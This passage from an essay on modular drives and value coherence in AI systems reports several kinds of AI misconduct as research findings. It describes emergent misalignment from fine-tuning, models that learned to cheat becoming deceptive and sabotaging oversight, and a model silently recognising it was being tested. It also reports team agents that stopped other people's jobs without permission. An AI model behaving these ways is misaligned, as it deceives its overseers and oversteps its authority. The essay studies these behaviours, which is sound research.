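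Every set of bad advice had this effect, and the matching sets of good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously absurd advice. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. According to Wang and colleagues, a team led by Turner found much stronger effects in small models with 14 billion weights, which gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

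Fine-tuning added or strengthened something in these models, and didn't only remove safety training that had kept existing bad values in check. The OpenAI researchers tested this on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, on a few narrow topics. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, much as the ordinary version did.

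The effect would be surprising in a system that stored its values separately for each subject. Suppose engineers retrained the part of the household robot that forecasts gas bills until its forecasts became careless. If that part were separate from the rest, the robot would still be as polite to guests and as careful near the stove as before. In GPT-4o, however, bad behaviour learned in one area spread to others. Language models therefore seem to organise whatever governs their conduct differently from their skills. Grammar and arithmetic depend on largely separate neurons, but changing how a model treats one subject can change how it treats all of them.

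To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of *features*, using only a few at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction, which strengthens or weakens the feature. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. The researchers steered the model with each of the 1,000 that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and narrowed them down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

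The most powerful of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, during its original training on a huge body of text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice favours any change that makes such advice more likely, including strengthening a villainous character. The model then also acquires that character's views on other subjects, such as banks.

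An experiment with reinforcement learning supports the idea that the characters were already in the model. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Although a score carries very little information, rewarding bad advice was enough to make o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned. The scores could have this effect by selecting a villain the model already knew, without describing one in detail.

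Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features in a million web documents of the kind used to train models. The documents most closely connected with the features contained recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fiction may therefore give a language model features that influence its behaviour much as inherited drives influence an animal's.

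### One shared variable or several personas

Wang and colleagues' results could mean that a language model has a single variable, something like how good a character it is playing, that affects its conduct on every subject. The model's values would then be unified, even if its skills were highly modular. The results could also mean that several characters compete for control, which would be closer to Minsky's picture of a mind.

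Part of the evidence for a shared variable is that different experiments agree. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of persona directions that researchers can extract before any misaligned fine-tuning. It also cites earlier findings that separately trained misaligned models have nearly the same direction in their activations, and that training on different narrow tasks changes overlapping parts of the weights. If every subject had its own values, we would not expect training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code to change the same variable.

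Attempts to repair misaligned models give more evidence. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, which could hardly have happened if the problem were confined to programming. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A model can evidently return to good conduct overall while keeping a bad habit in the area where the misalignment began.

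The differences between the ten features are evidence for several personas. The features are related but not equivalent, and many concern kinds of sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in features for sarcasm, and those trained on subtly wrong advice showed more in a feature for understatement. No fine-tuned model's behaviour could be predicted exactly from any one feature. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

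Vetter and colleagues found a pattern in four other models that looks even more like competition. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the characters people use to get round safety training, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal. Some models also mention such characters in their reasoning. The original o3-mini often stated that it was answering as ChatGPT, whereas a version rewarded for insecure code referred to a "bad boy persona".

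These findings fit together if a model has a few broad tendencies that each affect many subjects. Both interpretations would then be partly right, because the tendencies are shared across subjects and there is more than one of them. It is unclear whether these tendencies blend or compete. Suppose a household robot with both an assistant's persona and a villain's answers twenty questions. All twenty answers may be slightly nasty if the personas blend, whereas fifteen may be kind and five vicious if they compete. Only in the second case would control switch between personas from one answer to the next, but the average score for nastiness could be the same in both, so an average rate of misalignment can't distinguish them.

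Even competing personas needn't be subagents. A feature can make villainous text more likely without looking for new means when the usual ones fail or protecting its own influence. That 120 ordinary examples could suppress the misalignment suggests that nothing in the model was defending it. This is weak evidence, because defending it would have required some understanding of the training and some way to affect it. On present evidence, a persona is closer to a drive than a subagent, though the model may behave like a planner while playing a character who plans.

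A different explanation is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as each of its original characters would. If the assistant still turned harmful although the characters remained distinct, a shift towards villainous characters could cause misalignment without any collapse. If keeping the characters distinct prevented the misalignment, collapse would be the better explanation. Broad misbehaviour would then show that the model had stopped keeping its characters apart, rather than that one of them had become dominant.

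### Putting boundaries in on purpose

Engineers can build separate parts into a model rather than waiting for them to emerge during training. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The main purpose is to save computation, since most experts are idle at any moment. Engineers set the boundaries between the experts, but what each expert does depends on training.

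In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what individual experts do in OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses eight per layer for each token, chosen by a router. They overwrote the weights of one expert at a time with random numbers. Losing some experts mainly hurt grammar, while losing others mainly hurt the understanding of meaning. By overwriting certain groups of experts, they could imitate the speech of patients with two kinds of brain damage, one that disrupts grammar and one that leaves speech fluent but confused. Imitating the grammatical disorder required damage to experts throughout the model, while the disorder of meaning came from more localised damage.

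They then left the damaged experts as they were and retrained the rest on ordinary conversation, which restored a significant part of the lost ability. This is encouraging for research on stroke recovery, but it also suggests a problem with removing an unwanted drive by deleting the expert that contains it. If other experts can relearn grammar, further training that still rewarded the drive could presumably bring it back. A lasting goal would also probably not be confined to one expert. The router may choose a different set of eight experts for the next token, so a goal that lasted through a whole conversation would need support from something that persisted through those changes.

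Training can also push experts towards particular roles. Han and colleagues report that the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, a model that AlKhamissi and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, has experts that specialise in the same way as networks in the brain. This specialisation preserved the model's reasoning ability and made it easier to interpret and steer. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) argues more generally that modular design makes an agent easier to control and interpret, because the boundaries between modules are clearer, and lets engineers retrain one module without overhauling the system. The benefits are real, but an inspector can't tell where a model's priorities are from its division into language, logic and social reasoning.

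*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design, GRACE, that puts moral reasons in a separate module. The paper argues that most current systems "flatten" everything into a single procedure for choosing actions, so nobody can tell whether a system did something because it was useful or because it was right. In GRACE, a moral module uses explicit rules to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can be almost any existing AI agent, then chooses the most useful action among them. A guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it is not of a permitted kind.

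The designers illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module has a rule protecting private information, including the patient's location, so it permits only actions that keep the location private, and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above the privacy rule. Anyone can read the new rule and see why it was added, which would be impossible if the lesson were spread over billions of weights.

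Suppose the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The module has another rule about following a patient's express wishes, and nothing ranks that rule against the one about reporting harm. The module therefore permits both options, and the decision-making module has to choose. If the decision-making module chooses to report the danger, the guard checks that the phone number belongs to an emergency service.

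In this example, the readable moral module doesn't make the hardest choice, which is whether to override the patient's wishes. Its preferences are incomplete, like the pizza committee's, so a neural network whose reasons nobody can read makes the choice instead. The network may base it on a careful estimate of the danger or on whatever its training happened to reward. An adviser could add a ranking after seeing the result, but only for gaps that have already caused trouble. Jahn and colleagues have built two early implementations as proofs of concept and plan to evaluate the full design, including how far moral guidance reduces the agent's usefulness and whether it works reliably in new situations.

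GRACE is at least meant to put the system's moral commitments in one place. In other modular systems, an inspector could read every module correctly and still miss what the whole system promotes. Suppose the household robot's arbitrator gives slightly more weight to obedience after every complaint, which is a sensible way to learn what people want. One of the two residents complains whenever a room is a degree too cool, and the other hardly ever complains. After a year, the robot heats the whole house to suit the first resident. The thrift part's goal is a low gas bill, the obedience part's goal is to satisfy both residents equally, and the arbitrator follows a simple rule about complaints. None of them has the goal of favouring whoever complains most. To detect that bias, an inspector would have to work out how the parts interact over months, or check the temperatures in the house.

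### Reading a network that nobody divided

Researchers can sometimes use the persona features to detect a tendency before it affects behaviour, so monitoring the toxic persona feature could give developers an early warning. Wang and colleagues found that this feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models' answers still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but also scored zero on the main test.

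But the OpenAI researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. An inspector looking for an unknown drive in a finished model would have none of these advantages. The researchers also looked only at activity on the training examples, without the questions that reveal misalignment, and four of the relevant features, including the toxic persona, were still among the 100 that had increased most. Someone examining that list might have noticed them, but showing that a feature causes bad behaviour is harder if nobody knows which behaviour to test for.

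Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's activations into ordinary language by training two copies of the model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. Anthropic used this method before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. This is useful for detecting parts that behave well only while their makers are checking. Because training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

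This field, called interpretability, was originally much more ambitious. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had aimed mainly to understand networks completely, by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is less useful. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier, as Smith and several colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

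Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding the parts themselves. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network without enough neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Methods like sparse autoencoders try to separate these concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that model, and that its later layers looked incoherent because of ordinary design flaws and weak tools. With an improved design, nearly all the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

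If that is right, researchers could study skill modules more directly. It would help them less with motives, because a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain what the neurons do together. In the same way, someone could describe the robot's three parts correctly and still not know whose comfort it favours.

A drive that matters only in rare situations may also be hard to detect. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model relies mostly on a small part of its network for any given text. In a LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that interpretability was supposed to reveal unexpected and harmful behaviour, including behaviour in situations unlike the training data. An average over ordinary text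 is weak evidence about those situations. A drive to guard the charger might have almost no effect on a robot's activations in a house with a socket in every room, so an inspector who discarded everything with a small average effect could discard that drive, even though it might matter in a power cut.

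## Whether separate drives can be combined into consistent action

Engineers who build an agent from drives they defined themselves know what each part promotes, so they don't have to search a trained network for its drives. They still have to turn several sets of preferences into one course of action. Researchers have worked on this problem for decades with small learning agents, and more recently with teams of complete AI agents.

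### Adding up the scores

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a simple design. Each module has its own reward and learns to estimate how much of that reward will follow each possible action. These estimates are called Q-values. The arbitrator adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. This works better than having each module recommend an action, because two modules with different top-scoring actions may both give a high score to the same second choice, and the arbitrator can find it only if it has all the scores.

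Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps away counts for 0.81.

Suppose a robot with two modules, A and B, stands at a junction. Going left earns A 1 point and B nothing, and going right earns B 1 point and A nothing. Going straight is a compromise that earns each module 0.6. The robot can also wait, which earns nothing and leaves it at the same junction. The compromise gives the highest summed reward, 1.2.

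Whether the arbitrator finds this plan depends on what the modules assume will happen after a wait. If A assumes the robot will go left next and B assumes it will go right, each values waiting at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting then totals 1.8 and beats the compromise. The scores are the same at every later step, so the robot waits forever.

| Action | Module A | Module B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
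| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Wait, if each module expects its own favourite next | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wait, if both modules expect the compromise next | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |

Each module's forecast would be correct if that module alone controlled the robot, but the two forecasts can't both come true. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) compare the stall to Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. Tossing a coin would save the donkey, since its options are equally good, but it wouldn't help the robot, because waiting scores higher than any useful action.

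The arbitrator needs the highest total score that any single later action could achieve. Self-centred modules each supply the score of their own best action. The sum of those scores is never lower than the total the arbitrator needs, and it is higher whenever the modules favour different actions. The design therefore overrates exactly the situations where the drives conflict.

The robot can stall even if it has no option to wait. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent with a wall behind it and three fruits, each two steps away in a different direction. Walking into the wall leaves every fruit two steps away and scores 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. Stepping towards one fruit moves the agent away from the other two and scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

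### Learning from what the arbitrator does

The stall disappears if the modules learn from what the robot actually does, as they do with a method called Sarsa. Russell and Zimdars found that the arbitrator reaches the best policy for the summed reward when the modules use Sarsa, but not when they use ordinary Q-learning. Q-learning trains each module as if the robot's next action will be the one that module rates highest.

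In the example, module A would learn that one wait is followed by another. If it fully corrected its estimate each time, the value of waiting would fall from 0.9 to 0.81, then to 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590, and B's estimate would fall in the same way. After the fourth correction, the total for waiting is 1.18, below the compromise's 1.2, so the robot takes the compromise. Both modules then predict that a wait will lead to the compromise, which makes waiting worth 0.54 to each of them, and the robot keeps choosing the compromise.

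Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for modules that predict the arbitrator's choice and estimate the reward they will each receive after it. Because all the modules evaluate the same future, their scores add up to exactly the score that a single agent would calculate from the summed reward. An agent can therefore keep its drives completely separate and still have coherent values. Its utility function is the kind of weighted sum that appears in Harsanyi's theorem. Training also doesn't encourage the modules to exaggerate, because it corrects each estimate towards the reward that actually follows. It could encourage exaggeration if it instead rewarded modules for having their preferred actions chosen.

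The proof requires every module to observe the whole situation. Engineers often split up a task so that each module can ignore most of it, and a module with a narrow view can't always predict what the arbitrator will do. Laroche and colleagues tested this in a game like Pac-Man, with two ghosts and 75 places where a fruit might be. Each place had its own module, which observed only that fruit and the player's position. Eating a fruit added 1 point to the score, and touching a ghost subtracted 10.

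With self-centred modules and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With modules that tried to predict the arbitrator, it played almost perfectly at the same discount factor, although the proof didn't cover them. With modules that assumed it would move at random, the player never stalled, but it rarely finished the fruit. These modules overestimated the risk of running into a ghost, so the player was too cautious near them.

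Self-centred modules also played almost perfectly when the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.4. At the junction, waiting scores twice the discount factor, so it beats the compromise only if the discount factor is above 0.6. But a low discount factor does not reliably prevent waiting. With four modules that each had a separate goal worth 1 and no compromise available, waiting would score highest at any discount factor above 0.25. Short-sighted agents also miss distant rewards. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the modules that predicted the arbitrator did better than the short-sighted ones, even with noise of a hundred times the variance.

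### Changing priorities and fixed limits

Learning from the agent's actual behaviour causes problems when priorities change. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, simulated an agent that could collect two kinds of juice, and they repeatedly switched which one mattered more. While the agent pursued the second juice, the module for the first learned how much of the first juice the agent would collect while pursuing the second. Its estimates deteriorated, and the agent was slow to adapt when the first juice became important again. A household robot could have the same problem if its thrift module learned all summer while the arbitrator gave obedience nearly all the weight.

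Self-centred modules don't forget in this way, because their estimates don't depend on current priorities, but they bring back the original error. In another of Mahajan and Seymour's examples, an agent makes two moves and cannot wait. When both juices are equally important, going left is really worth 3.5 and going right 4.5. The combined estimates are 5 for each direction, because each module's estimate is calculated as if the second move will be the best one for its own juice. The agent therefore picks the worse direction half the time. It never stalls, so an observer might not notice the error.

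Mahajan and Seymour recommend combining the scores with a "soft maximum" instead of a sum. The result is close to the highest score, and a setting called the temperature determines how close. Modules can then learn separately, and the arbitrator can recombine their scores correctly when priorities change. In a simulated building with four rooms and three goals, an agent using this method adapted better than the alternatives. But Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that the method maximises something other than a weighted sum. At the junction, with equal weights and a temperature of 0.1, going left or right scores about 0.93 and the compromise only 0.6, because a soft maximum gives a higher score to satisfying one module completely than to satisfying both fairly well.

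The arbitrator can also add up the modules' scores without tying what they learn to the agent's current behaviour. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues prove that one such method finds the correct separate scores, at least in problems small enough to store every value in a table. The correct scores still depend on the arbitrator's weights, so the modules need to know the weights or relearn when they change. Juozapaitis and colleagues were mainly interested in explaining an agent's decisions. An engineer who asks why the robot didn't go left can see that going left would have raised A's score by 0.4 and lowered B's by 0.6, which is much easier to interpret than a neuron's activity.

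Some drives don't fit into a sum. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that a fixed formula can turn many drives into one number, but they think the difficulty lies in drives that act as limits, as many bodily needs do because going too far is fatal. Suppose an animal can get 1 unit of food from a safe bush, or 10 from a meadow where it has a 2% chance of dying, and its fear limits its average risk to 1%. It gets the most food within that limit by choosing between them at random each day, with equal odds, for an average of 5.5 units.

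No sum of a food score and a danger score can rank the coin toss above both the bush and the meadow. An animal that followed the total would go to the meadow every day if the meadow scored higher, and never if the bush did. This animal therefore violates the independence condition, even though its behaviour is steady and its drives are not competing for control. An engineer who gave a robot a strict risk budget would deliberately build in the same violation.

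### Four needs in one body

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether separate drives could be an advantage. Their simulated agent had to maintain four internal levels, like blood sugar or hydration. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent moved around a grid with a different resource in each corner, so the other levels kept dropping while it restored one.

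One version of the agent had a single network rewarded for reducing overall discomfort. The other had four smaller networks, one for each need, and an arbitrator that added up their Q-values. Each version had about 1.09 million weights and trained for 30,000 steps.

The modular agent explored better. Learning agents usually need an initial period of random moves, or they may settle for the first tolerable habit they find. The single network improved as the researchers lengthened this period, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent needed almost no random moves to do at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the conflict between needs makes the agent explore, because when thirst takes it to the water, the hunger module learns about a corner it would never have favoured.

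The modular agent also handled a sudden disturbance better. Halfway through, the researchers held one level at 20, far outside the range either agent had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels near their targets, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The formula for discomfort may explain part of this difference. The single network's discomfort was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four levels' distances from their targets. With the other levels on target, moving one level from 3 below target to 2 below reduces discomfort from 9 to 4, for a reward of 5. But if another level is stuck 15 above its target, it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum, and the same improvement gives the single network a reward of only about 0.14. The module responsible for the improved level still receives the full 5. A single network rewarded with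 the plain sum of the four modules' rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

These experiments were also a weak test of the stall. Dulberg and colleagues used self-centred Q-learning modules with a discount factor of 0.5, chosen because it suited the single network best. At the junction, that discount factor would make waiting worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the agent would take the compromise. It also makes an agent very short-sighted, since a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value.

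A longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), later tested modular agents in a wider range of simulated environments. The modular agents again adapted better to change, and they still kept their levels under control as the number of needs grew. The researchers attributed this to better exploration and to each module's more efficient representation of what was relevant to it.

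The advantage of modularity seems to depend on how hard the task is for a single learner. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) simulated a recycling plant with a sorting machine and two presses. In the modular version, one agent chose between 2 sorting modes and another chose among 11 actions for the presses. The single agent chose among all 22 combinations, and its reward was the sum of the two modular agents' rewards. Both versions wasted turns on impossible actions, such as using a press that was already busy, and both learned badly, though the modular one did better. When the researchers blocked impossible actions, both improved greatly and the single agent finished slightly ahead.

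Both performed worse than a simple rule, which was to sort for whichever material was most plentiful and press the fullest container as soon as a press was free. Maus and colleagues trained each system from only one random starting point, so the small difference between the two versions means little. The experiment also didn't test the hardest part of combining drives, because the two agents controlled different machines and no arbitrator had to choose between them.

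### Teams whose members share a goal

In most teams of AI agents, a manager divides up the work, each member completes a share, and the team's choices are whatever results from combining those shares. These teams have nothing like Q-decomposition's arbitrator or the controller that made the high-level decisions for each agent in Project Sid.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model, across five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program to select which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, who couldn't message each other. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging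 one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient within $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. A program that stayed within $1,000 could treat only 14 people and so catch at most half the cases. The task therefore measured how each system traded off saving lives against saving money.

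Teams were more willing than single agents to miss cases. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The members of a team had no conflicting goals, and each ran on a model that chose more cautiously when working alone. These teams didn't reliably meet Harsanyi's condition of respecting unanimous preferences, because no member was responsible for deciding how cautious the finished program should be.

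Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

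If each of the nine agents had behaved as it did alone, the teams would have tested the program at least as often as a single agent did, and probably more often. Mythos Preview's teams tested less often, so being in a team must have changed how the agents behaved. The change isn't obviously a fault in any one of them. An agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it disagreed would be dangerous, and developers train agents to stay within their instructions. But in a team, the same restraint can mean that no agent takes responsibility for the whole program.

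Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making every programmer personally responsible for safety didn't either. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file. The specification alone helped modestly, apparently by making the agents' separate decisions more cautious; it didn't make them test more. The safety lead made the team test and repair its program much as a single agent would.

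### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a case closer to competing drives, in which each agent worked for a different person and all of them needed the same limited resource. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and five models. In some scenarios researchers shared a computing budget, in others programmers tried to get fixes into a shared codebase before a deadline, and in others urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two Claude models in teams whose members could message each other. For the computing budget and the codebase, the figures are shares of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got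 another.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Codebase | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

Large teams sharing the computing budget often did very little. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead told to rank jobs by value improved results at every team size, and teams of four or eight with such a lead outperformed the coordinator.

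Runs in which agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without such interference. Agents using GPT or Qwen models interfered between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The score counted only the total value of completed jobs, so it didn't measure whether agents respected other people's work or shared the budget fairly.

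Much of the trouble came from missing information, as it did when one part of the household robot read the calendar and another read the messages. In the clinic, when each patient's facts arrived in several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's teams succeeded 57% of the time and the coordinator 93%. When all the facts arrived in one call, the teams succeeded 93% of the time and the coordinator 97%. A coordinator sees every request, so the comparison changes both the number of agents and what they know.

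In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed when the facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end, so better information wouldn't have prevented every failure. Often that agent had booked a later appointment to avoid moving a routine patient. Clearer instructions about priorities and following up on information raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. So separate agents can serve separate people and still do better than one agent, provided someone has settled which claims come first.

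In a fourth set of scenarios, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One person always had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had reached its context before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed attempts by Opus 5 and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without this change. When they instead put one agent in charge of checkout, only 47% succeeded, since that agent could still order too early.

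A team can also do badly because its members are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that chose between services with limited capacity. In two models, groups whose members all received the same random number did worse than groups whose members received different ones, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. This is probably because agents with identical inputs tend to make identical choices, so they crowd into one service and leave room in the other, even though each agent's choice may be sensible on its own.

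Well-behaved parts guarantee consistent action only under conditions like those at the junction, where both modules see the whole situation, the exchange rate between them is fixed, and each learns from the arbitrator's actual choices. Teams of AI agents rarely meet these conditions, because their members see different messages, often nobody has set an exchange rate, and developers mostly train and test them one at a time. An agent that behaves well alone is somewhat less likely to sabotage its team deliberately, but how it behaves alone is a poor predictor of the trade-offs the team will make.

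Testing a team on one task may not help much either. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents build a news recommender that had to balance attracting readers against spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, so a test on the recommender alone would have made Mythos Preview look like the safest model for a team. The three behaviours that explained most of the sepsis gap explained much less of the recommender gap.

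## Whether preferences become more consistent as models become more capable

Omohundro argued that incoherence is wasteful and that capable systems eliminate waste. If so, strong language models should have more consistent preferences than weak ones. Researchers can test this from a model's choices alone. They offer it many pairs of options and look for preferences that run in a circle, like those of Gustafsson's professor.

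### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked which each would prefer. They also swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers, because many models favour the option in a particular position.

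They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility and a spread. The larger the gap between two averages relative to the spreads, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher average. Suppose a parrot averages 1.0 and a kayak 0.4, and the difference between their utilities has a standard deviation of 0.6. The gap is then one standard deviation, so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of averages and spreads predicts choices across all the pairs, the model behaves roughly like an agent with a single utility function.

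The fit was better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Deciding each pair by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight ways to decide three pairs are circular.

Larger models also did better on several stricter tests. The value they gave to a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves, as with the winner of an election. They valued intermediate situations more nearly in proportion to how likely those were to lead to a good outcome. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A simple formula could also predict an outcome's utility from the models' activations, and it was more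 accurate for larger models.

These are the strongest results in favour of growing coherence, but some have other explanations. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences. However, a model that always picked the first option would appear to choose each outcome half the time once the order of the options was swapped, so larger models might look more decisive only because position affects them less. The question also required an answer of A or B, which left no way to indicate a gap in the model's preferences.

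One of their findings even suggests a kind of inconsistency that grows with scale. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value drops steeply over the first few months and more gently after that, and this curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. An agent with such a curve might, for example, divide each sum by 1 plus half the number of months it has to wait. It would take $1,000 now over $1,300 next month, because 1,300 / 1.5 is only 867. But it would prefer $1,300 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, since 1,300 / 7.5 = 173 and 1,000 / 7 = 143. If it calculated the same way a year later, it would switch to the $1,000. The experiment didn't test whether models reverse themselves like this. An agent that did would undermine its own plans even though it had one smooth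 utility function on any given day and no rival drives.

### Choices the model has to carry out

People often say they would choose one thing and then choose another, and models may do the same. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made models do whichever task they picked. The 20 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 12 on a capability index, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 57. In one experiment, the models chose between two questions from a set of 200, mostly from Quora, and then answered the one they chose. In another, they chose between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of realistic tasks, and then started on it.

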